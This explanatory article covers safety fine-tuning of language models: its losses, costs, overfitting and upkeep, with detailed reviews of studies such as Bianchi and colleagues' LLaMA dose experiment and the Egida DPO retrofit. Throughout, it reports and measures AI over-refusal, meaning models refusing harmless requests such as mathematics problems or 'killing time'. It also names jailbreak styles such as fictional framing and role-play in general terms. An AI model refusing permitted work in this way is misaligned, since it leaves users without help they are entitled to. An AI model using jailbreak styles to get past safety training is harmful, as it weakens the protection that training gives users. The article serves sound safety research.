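# Fine-tuning language models on custom safety datasets: cost, overfitting and upkeep

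## What safety fine-tuning is and how its costs are counted

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data chosen to make its behaviour safer. Developers usually do it to correct a fault in a model that people already use. For example, a shop's AI assistant might give out a customer's address, or a general chatbot might explain how to break into a house. The developer collects prompts that lead to such responses, adds the responses the model should give instead, and trains the model on them. This safety dataset may contain a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

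A developer can also leave the model unchanged and write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every request. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. With a cautionary system prompt, the model fully refused 87.5% of the unsafe prompts, up from 23.5%, but it also fully refused 9.6% of the safe ones, up from 0.8%. The researchers judged system prompts a crude and inconsistent tool, at least for the models of 2023, and thought that better calibration would need methods such as fine-tuning.

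### From text predictor to chat model

A chat model begins as a base model. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large amount of text, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

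That further training, or post-training, usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare responses to the same prompt, and the model being trained learns to favour the better kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach at OpenAI with 40 contractors, about 13,000 prompts for the first step and 33,000 prompts with ranked responses for the second. Datasets are now much larger. For OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset, supplies 10,957 of the instruction examples, about half a percent. Many developers now add a last stage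 in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding tasks and training reinforces the correct ones.

A chat model has normally had some safety training before its release, but not every stage of training makes it safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers at each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model answered 39.0% of the requests unsafely, and the instruction-tuned model 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, and the final chat model answered 3.9% unsafely. The stages differ in both data and method, so these figures cannot show which of them caused the rise.

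Safety fine-tuning of a deployed model comes after all of this. The developer applies the same methods again to the finished chat model, using a much smaller and narrower dataset. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most common situation, because pretraining a large model costs tens of millions of dollars while good models are free to download.

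### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given response token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where the target response is most unlike what the model would have written. The sum covers only the response tokens. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) writes the same loss with a mask that gives prompt tokens a weight of zero, so the model learns to write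 responses, not prompts. Nothing in the formula represents the reason for a refusal, so if every refusal in the dataset opens with the same apology, the model learns to write that apology too.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to each prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss, shown here for a single pair:

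$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)$$

The model in training is $P_\theta$, as before, and $P_0$ is a frozen copy from before training began. The shift $s(y)$ measures how much more or less likely the response $y$ has become. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. At the start, both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. The update gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely,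 as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses during training, and either a reward model (a second network fitted to people's preferences) or a checking program scores them. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert considers this far more costly than instruction tuning and warns of over-optimization, since the score is at best a proxy for what people want.

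The following invented example, for a pharmacy's chatbot, shows what the two simpler methods need.

| Part of the example | Text | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I've run out of my blood pressure tablets. How many of my husband's should I take?" | SFT and DPO |
| Good response | "Please don't take his. They may be a different drug or a different strength. A pharmacist can often arrange an emergency supply today." | Target in SFT, preferred response in DPO |
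| Bad response | "Two should be about right if his are the smaller size." | Rejected response in DPO only |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) settles a separate matter, namely which weights change, and works with either loss. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d or $k$. The matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted in GPT-3 have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so each holds 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ with a rank of 4 hold 98,304 in total. Across the whole model, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file saved after each run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour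 is unchanged when training begins, and a developer can later subtract $BA$ to restore the original model.

### Three measures

The failure rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training) call it the attack success rate. The false refusal rate, also known as over-refusal or exaggerated safety, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Capability loss is the fall in scores on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, after safety fine-tuning.

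A developer who watches only the failure rate can reach zero with a model that refuses everything. A model can also refuse many harmless requests and still answer harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between false refusals and harmful answers (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while for DeepSeek-R1-7B the rates were 0.26% and 29.7%. These results show that a model can have a low failure rate without many false refusals, but because they compare different models, they don't show whether a developer can lower one rate in a given model without raising the other.

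Both rates depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by first declining to help with "killing" time at an airport and then listing ways to pass it. Its false refusal rate is 38% if only full refusals count, and about 60% if partial refusals are included.

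Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax, and removed much of it by mixing updates on pretraining text into the training run. In safety fine-tuning, developers similarly add ordinary instruction examples to the safety examples so that the model keeps its other abilities.

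### Three kinds of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples instead of the lesson they were meant to teach. In surface overfitting, it reacts to words or formats common in the safety dataset rather than to the harm in a request. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 answered that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes that each training step linking a toxic prompt to a refusal also makes refusal more likely for any prompt the model processes in a similar way, which often includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary. In its experiments, safety training brought two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to a defence success rate above 90%, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The wording of the training responses also contributes.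 In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on the explanation alone, without the sentence that declines the request, reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe.

Distribution overfitting occurs when a model behaves well on prompts like those in its training dataset but badly on different ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests rephrased as commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained only on questions obeyed harmful commands more often than those trained on commands.

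Evaluation overfitting occurs when a safety score improves without a matching improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure. A simple way to score refusals is to look for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but a model that learned to apologise and then comply would pass. Judge models, which are language models that grade another model's responses, are more common today, but they also make errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered unsafe requests with single characters, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. These errors made the model look worse than it was, but a developer who picks the version with the best score will tend to select for errors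 that make a model look better. The usual protection is a held-out evaluation, a test that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing a method, and that preferably differs in kind from the training data.

### Costs and upkeep

The first cost is writing and checking data. Language models now do much of the writing, as when Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo draft the safe responses, but people still have to read the results. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues sorted 2,949 dangerous requests into 27 topics by hand. Training compute can be the smallest cost. The same team put it at $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for a 72-billion-parameter model.

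Evaluation can take more work than one would expect from the training run. XSTest has only 450 prompts, but testing five model set-ups with two annotations per response required 4,500 human labels. Judge models make larger tests practical (Al Hasan and Biswas collected about 14.3 million verdicts), but someone has to check the judge. When five members of Garcia-Gasulla's team labelled responses to 1,000 requests, Llama Guard agreed with them in 77.67% of the cases they felt able to decide. The human raters agreed with one another slightly less often, in 75.48% of cases. With that much disagreement about what is unsafe, a difference of a point or two between two versions of a model is weak evidence of progress.

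A model loses usefulness when safety fine-tuning makes it refuse harmless requests or do worse on ordinary tasks. This loss doesn't appear on any invoice, and users bear most of it.

These costs recur, for four reasons:

- New failures turn up. Finding a jailbreak takes only access to the model and some imagination, and safety training often fails to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, so Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expect developers to tune repeatedly.
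- The policy changes. If the pharmacy's chatbot may not discuss doses this year and may next year, some of the old examples teach the wrong behaviour, and someone has to find and rewrite them.
- The developer trains the model further for another purpose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour through training on something new.
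- A new base model replaces the old one. LoRA's matrices are corrections to one particular $W_0$ and do not fit another model. Preference data carries over only in part: Garcia-Gasulla's team built a separate set for each of its four models, because the rejected responses were that model's own unsafe answers.

### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how the failure rate and the false refusal rate combine. A chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Safety fine-tuning cuts the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of harmless requests that are refused from 1% to 3%.

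| Error | Requests at risk | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a harmful request | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | −160 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 99,000 | 990 | 2,970 | +1,980 |

The tuning avoids 160 harmful answers and adds 1,980 wrong refusals, about 12 for every harmful answer avoided. The rate of harmful answers falls by 16 points and the rate of wrong refusals rises by only 2, but there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. The result therefore depends on the mix of traffic as well as the tuning. If 10% of the requests were harmful, the same rates would avoid 1,600 harmful answers and add 1,800 wrong refusals, close to one for one. At 0.1%, they would avoid 16 and add 1,998. A benchmark with similar numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, such as XSTest, doesn't show this effect, so a developer has to estimate the share of harmful requests from the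 product's own traffic.

The count leaves out how severe each error is. If an average harmful answer does damage $H$ and an average wrong refusal does damage $R$, the tuning reduces total damage when $160H > 1{,}980R$, or when a harmful answer is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Röttger and colleagues argue that a false refusal makes a model less helpful but does not obviously cause harm, so for many products some false refusals are acceptable in exchange for a significantly safer model. That is easier to accept when the refused user wanted to know how to kill a Python process, and can look it up elsewhere, than when a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. Harmful answers vary just as widely in severity. The training data of Bianchi and colleagues includes both a request for a list of the worst insults and the guide to breaking into a house, and a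 harmful answer to either adds the same amount to the failure rate.

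## Adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to LLaMA

Bianchi and colleagues studied how many safety examples a model needs before it stops following harmful instructions, and what happens when it gets more. Their experiment, published in September 2023, used three base models: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. After training on ordinary instructions alone, these models complied with almost any request. The researchers read the tuned LLaMA 7B's responses to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They then repeated the training with safety examples mixed in, increasing the number from 100 to 2,000.

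### The mixture

Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written responses, supplied 20,000 general examples. The harmful prompts came from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which hired workers try to get harmful replies from a model. Those replies were unsuitable as training targets because many contain no refusal, and Anthropic advises against training chat models on them. So the researchers picked 2,000 questions at random, had GPT-3.5-turbo write new responses, most of them refusals, and reviewed these by hand. They also used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each question into a command.

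The training mixtures contained 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up between 0.5% and 9% of the whole mixture. Each model trained on its mixture four times. The team used LoRA with a rank of 4 on two matrices in each attention layer of the LLaMA models, and needed only two workstation graphics cards. The three models gave very similar results, so the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

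LLaMA had no chat behaviour yet when it was trained on the safety and general examples together. This differs from correcting a finished chat model, though developers can also mix in safety examples when teaching a safe model a new task.

### Harmful answers by dose

The harmful test prompts included 100 malicious instructions, 178 instructions that call for hate speech, 40 on controversial subjects such as vaccination, 100 that recommend something physically dangerous, and 100 harmful questions. The team trained a small language model on ratings by Anthropic's workers and used it to score each response from 0 (harmless) to 4.

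The scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. With 500 examples, LLaMA 7B averaged 1.22 on the malicious instructions. MPT-7B-chat, a public chat model of the time whose training data included Anthropic's dialogues, averaged 1.65. It often claimed not to have understood the question instead of refusing, a common reply in those dialogues.

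Most of this evidence comes from two automatic graders, both with known faults. The scoring model was trained only on red-team conversations, so it also marked helpful answers to harmless questions as harmful. The researchers trained a second version with 2,000 helpful examples added and found the same pattern. The other grader was OpenAI's content moderation service. An OpenAI model had also generated the training responses, which the researchers acknowledge as a source of bias. As a check, two of them compared responses by hand without knowing which model had produced each one, and they also favoured the safety-tuned models. All the tests used direct requests. The researchers did not try jailbreaks, which they expected would work for expert attackers.

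### Ordinary ability and false refusals

Adding safety data had no visible effect on the ordinary benchmarks. In the table, BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes-or-no questions, OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and PIQA tests physical common sense. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 300 instructions for which ChatGPT chose the model's response over an older OpenAI model's.

| Safety examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
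|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The differences between rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. The first three tests also compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, so a model cannot refuse to answer. These tests can detect lost knowledge but not a new tendency to refuse.

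For that, the researchers used 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, ten of each of five kinds:

- words with a second, harmless meaning ("Where can I shoot a photo?")
- figurative language, such as killing time
- harmless targets, such as killing weeds in a garden
- real discrimination against groups that make no sense as victims, such as black olives
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups, such as a question about why gay people cannot time travel

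False refusals increased with the number of safety examples. The model trained on 2,000 gave an exaggerated safety response to more than half of these prompts. With only 50 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can show the trend but not the difference between models trained on similar numbers of examples. Since 500 to 1,000 examples had already removed much of the harm, the second thousand probably increased false refusals more than it improved safety.

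Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data lacked harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as those in XSTest. They didn't test this, but adding such prompts has since become a common remedy for over-refusal.

### Commands, questions and opinions

Whether the models responded safely depended on how the researchers phrased the request. When they turned the hateful and controversial instructions into requests for an opinion by putting "Do you think that" in front, even the model trained without safety data gave safe responses. For example, it would disagree that violence against women is a migrants' issue, but models still produced unsafe text when told to write a reason why it is. A developer who checks a model by asking for its views will therefore learn little about what it will write on command.

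Training on safety examples phrased only as questions protected less well against harmful commands, but an even mix of questions and commands did about as well as commands alone with the same amount of data. A developer who collects failures from user reports therefore has reason to rewrite each one in more than one form. The test of opinions is narrow because nearly all of its prompts share one prefix, which the researchers list as a limitation.

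### Meta's larger test

Meta had run a similar but much larger experiment two months earlier. For *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They scored the six models with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The average safety score improved markedly with more safety data, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

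With all the safety data included, safety examples made up 10% of Meta's mixture. That was almost the same share as in the largest mixture of Bianchi and colleagues, but Meta used 50 times as many safety examples. False refusals also followed a similar pattern. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and applied it to ordinary prompts and to 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The false refusal rate rose on both sets as Meta added safety data. Even with all the safety data, it reached only about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on the borderline set.

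How much those refusals matter again depends on a product's traffic. Suppose a model refuses half of the harmless prompts that look dangerous. If one harmless request in 100 looks dangerous, the model wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless traffic. If one in five does, as might happen at a pharmacy or a computer security firm, it refuses 10%. An average helpfulness score over general prompts would not show this difference.

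Bianchi and colleagues did not know whether the amount of safety data needed depends on the size of the model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) indicates that it does. Its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety, and Meta found it harder to limit both harmful answers and false refusals in the smaller models. Meta also raised the share of borderline examples in the training data, and credits them with keeping false refusals low. The amounts measured on LLaMA 7B are therefore a poor guide for other models.

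### Harmless words that come to trigger refusals

Surface overfitting can start from the harmless words in a harmful prompt. For example, a safety dataset might pair "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" with a refusal. Only the word "fake" makes the request objectionable, but training links the refusal to the whole prompt, including the polite opening and the request for a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

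To create these triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt around them. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening it legally and securely. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. They then produced three paraphrases of each trigger, each further from the original than the last. The furthest version of the filing cabinet prompt asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

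The first test model was an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B that answered most harmful requests and refused 3.6% of the triggers. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused 100% of the triggers and 96% of the furthest paraphrases, which shows little more than that it now refused nearly everything. In a more informative second run, refusals had 20% of the weight in the loss and general data had 80%, and the model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the furthest paraphrases. Refusal therefore became less likely as prompts moved away from the harmful training data, but even for the furthest paraphrases the rate stayed far above the initial 3.6%.

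The researchers also compared a Llama 2 model's internal vectors for ordinary chat requests with its vectors for the triggers. The vectors for requests it refused were closer to those for the triggers than the vectors for requests it answered. This correlation is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it.

Their remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. They used 248 harmless examples built from the harmful training prompts and compared these with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 after SFT.

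| Test prompts | Measure | Before tuning | Alpaca data | Trigger-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (ordinary chat requests) | Refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | Refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard borderline prompts | Refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench (unsafe requests) | Answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
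| HEx-PHI (unsafe requests) | Answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The 248 matched examples clearly reduced false refusals more than 22,000 general ones did, but they also led to a few more harmful answers. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below the untuned model's level, but their own figures for this model contradict that on every harmless test set. The model still refused more than half of the borderline prompts.

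The Alpaca column also calls for caution. Its model refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, which makes it unusable. Bianchi and colleagues mixed a similar number of Alpaca examples with 2,000 safety examples, and their models still answered general instructions. The weight on refusals in the loss may explain the difference. If so, a developer who gives refusals less weight would gain less from matched data than the table suggests.

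The harmless examples have to stay close to the harmful prompts. When the researchers built them from looser paraphrases instead, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. When they used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, matched data lowered refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but the failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 8% to 25%, which is a much worse tradeoff for a product that receives many harmful requests.

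### The apology and the reason

Responses in a safety dataset are also more alike than its prompts. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 20.5% of the two-word sequences in responses were distinct in general instruction data, compared with 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% in three safety datasets. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. Its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture. These figures are useful mainly for the direction of the change, because a model trained without safety examples should not refuse 63% of safe prompts, and the paper oddly defines the measure as a "precision".

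*Refuse without Refusal* examines the repetition more directly, using the data that Bianchi and colleagues released. In that dataset, 1,922 of the 2,163 responses open with a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and continue with a rationale for refusing. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produce versions of 256 safety examples with the statement only, the rationale only, or both. They then trained four newer base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version combined with 1,024 Alpaca examples.

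For Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the statement reduced the false refusal rate on XSTest from 61% to 29%. Harmful compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. With GPT-5.1 as the grader, the MaliciousInstruct rate rose from 0% to 2%. The other three models also refused far fewer safe prompts without the statement, as did models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 20% after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on rationales and the statement.

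Several variations help to identify the cause:

- Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end lowered Llama's false refusals from 61% to 40%.
- Cutting the rationale to its first sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, gave 26%, so the length of the response does not explain the difference.
- Replacing the apology with "Thank you for asking!" in every safety response gave 56%. A fixed opening does much of the damage even when it contains no refusal.
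- Using 15 different refusal statements gave 45%, better than a single style but still well above the rationale alone.

In another experiment, the researchers attached the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those about drugs and stealing did not change. However, compliance with harmless prompts about money fell whichever word the researchers chose. Each figure is based on 50 prompts.

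These results suggest that the two explanations are connected. When safety responses share a fixed opening, the model can lower its loss on every safety example by producing the same first few tokens, which it can predict from any cue that the harmful prompts share. A rationale has to differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must use more of the request to predict it. Consistent with this, models trained on rationales that named the requested act refused fewer safe prompts than models trained on generic ones. Llama's refusal rate on safe prompts fell to 20% with specific rationales, compared with 34% with generic ones. A response such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is therefore a better training example than "Such behaviour is illegal".

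The same study repeated the dose experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's false refusal rate on XSTest.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

Harmful compliance on AdvBench was between 0% and 3% in all twelve cases. The first 256 examples provided nearly all the safety improvement this test could measure, and the other 1,792 mostly added false refusals when the responses were only an apology. Including rationales did not prevent this increase in every model. With rationales alone, Qwen2.5 7B's false refusal rate rose from 35% at 256 examples to 46% at 2,048.

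The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Bianchi and colleagues, because safety examples made up between 20% and 67% of these mixtures, the models went through the data ten times, and the judge model counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. That strict standard agreed well with human labels, and better than the looser one the researchers used for harmful prompts. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% of the safe prompts under the same standard and complied with 7% of the AdvBench requests. None of the small datasets matched Meta's full post-training on false refusals.

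Rewriting responses is the cheaper of the two remedies, because it needs no new prompts and a language model can do most of the rewriting. Ordinary abilities changed little on average, but Qwen2.5 7B scored 69% on school mathematics after training on rationales and 76% after training on both parts. Developers should therefore test the abilities their product depends on. Neither team tried the two remedies together. Anyone who does will need a different grader from the one Xue and colleagues used, which counted refusals by searching for set phrases, because a model trained on rationales can refuse a harmful request without using any of those phrases.

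## Retrofitting released models with 2,000 preference pairs

Unlike Bianchi and colleagues, who used base models, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from finished chat models. In February 2025 they applied DPO to Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Both families had already had safety training that included DPO, but the four models still gave harmful answers to 23.5% to 47.1% of the jailbreak prompts in the team's test. The researchers report that training on about 2,000 preference pairs removes much of this weakness at low cost.

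### The Egida dataset

The team built its dataset, Egida, from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public datasets. Language models had written about two thirds of them. The researchers checked the requests by hand, removed near-duplicates and grouped the 27 topics into nine broader ones. They combined each request with 20 jailbreak styles, which gave 61,830 prompts, including the original requests. To test whether safety would carry over to unfamiliar prompts, they kept three topics and nine jailbreak styles out of training.

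| | Training | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate and harassment, misinformation, dangerous acts and self-harm | Illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, health |
| Attack styles | 11 styles, including fictional framing, distraction, restrictions on wording, and code or document formats | 9 styles, including role-play and a teaching scenario |

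The held-out styles included those that had worked best against the original models, which made the test hard. However, one of the nine belongs to the same published family of attacks as two of the training styles.

The rejected responses in each model's preference data were its own unsafe answers to the training prompts. The preferred responses came from two unrelated small models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, which were given only the plain request and an instruction to answer as harmlessly as possible. Llama Guard filtered out unsafe responses, and the researchers reviewed the rest. When both models' responses were safe, they used Mistral's, because Phi mostly wrote one-line refusals. They paired the same safe response with every disguised version of a request so the model would learn to treat the disguised request like the plain one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

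The team used its human safety labels only to check Llama Guard, which graded the results. Five people rated 600 responses each. The three men labelled between 374 and 404 safe, and the two women labelled 300 and 351 safe. Five raters are too few to attribute the difference to gender, but the spread shows how much a failure rate can depend on who does the labelling. Llama Guard had also screened the preferred responses used in training, so the models may have learned partly what Llama Guard accepts.

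### Failure rates and false refusals

The team measured false refusals on OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 borderline prompts and a harder subset of about 1,000. The set is this large because an automated pipeline generates the prompts. In one example from *OR-Bench* (2024), a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a request that models should answer.

The table shows the four models before and after training on all their available pairs. The figures for the Qwen and Llama models come from model cards (the descriptions published with a model) by HPAI-BSC, the team's group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The two Qwen cards are *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*.

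| Model | Harmful answers, Egida test | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, hard subset | Open-ended knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% → 3.8% | 3.5% → 3.7% | 32.4% → 31.9% | 0.646 → 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% → 0.9% | 0.8% → 34.7% | 2.2% → 35.1% | 0.726 → 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.1% → 32.2% | 2.1% → 2.9% | 17.5% → 24.0% | 0.331 → 0.296 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5% → 12.5% | 1.5% → 1.6% | 10.2% → 17.0% | 0.771 → 0.768 |

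Of the four models, Llama 8B is the success. HPAI-BSC also tested it on ALERT, another set of harmful requests, combined with the held-out attacks, and its failure rate fell from 44.6% to 3.8%. False refusals and capability changed little.

Llama 70B has the lowest failure rate of the four models but is the least usable. It refuses about a third of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The last column of the table shows scores on a version of MMLU, a general knowledge test, in which the model writes out its answer and a program measures how much the wording overlaps with the correct answer. Llama 70B's score of 0.038 means almost no overlap. Yet HPAI-BSC reports that the model's average on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, rose from 0.575 to 0.577, and concludes that the model kept its factual knowledge but changed how it responds. A developer who looked only at the failure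 rate and the leaderboard average would have picked this model.

The Qwen models improved much less. After training, their average attack success rate over all the held-out styles was 12.5% for the large model and 32.2% for the small one, so the abstract's figure of around 5% for the most effective style cannot apply to them. False refusals on the hard subset also rose by six or seven percentage points in both Qwen models, which is unlikely to be noise with about 1,000 prompts. The paper nevertheless describes false refusals as relatively stable in every model except Llama 70B.

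The refusal figures again come from a search for set phrases. These include "harm reduction" and "unethical", so a helpful answer that used either would count as a refusal.

### From 2,000 pairs to 100,000

For three of the four models, most of the safety gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. The exception, Qwen 7B, kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data. Llama 70B's false refusals began to climb sharply after about 2,000 pairs, so stopping there would have kept most of its safety gain and avoided much of the rise in false refusals.

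The researchers then trained Llama 8B and Qwen 72B on 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. At 50,000, Llama 8B's false refusals reached as high as 35% on OR-Bench and 70% on the hard subset. Its open-ended knowledge score was already clearly worse at 10,000. Qwen 72B's refusals stayed level even at 100,000, though it lost around 10% on the OpenLLM Leaderboard. False refusals had also grown with the amount of safety data in LLaMA 7B, but Qwen 72B shows that this growth is not inevitable. The researchers filled the larger sets with unlabelled examples from other sources, which changed their content, so quantity may not be the only cause.

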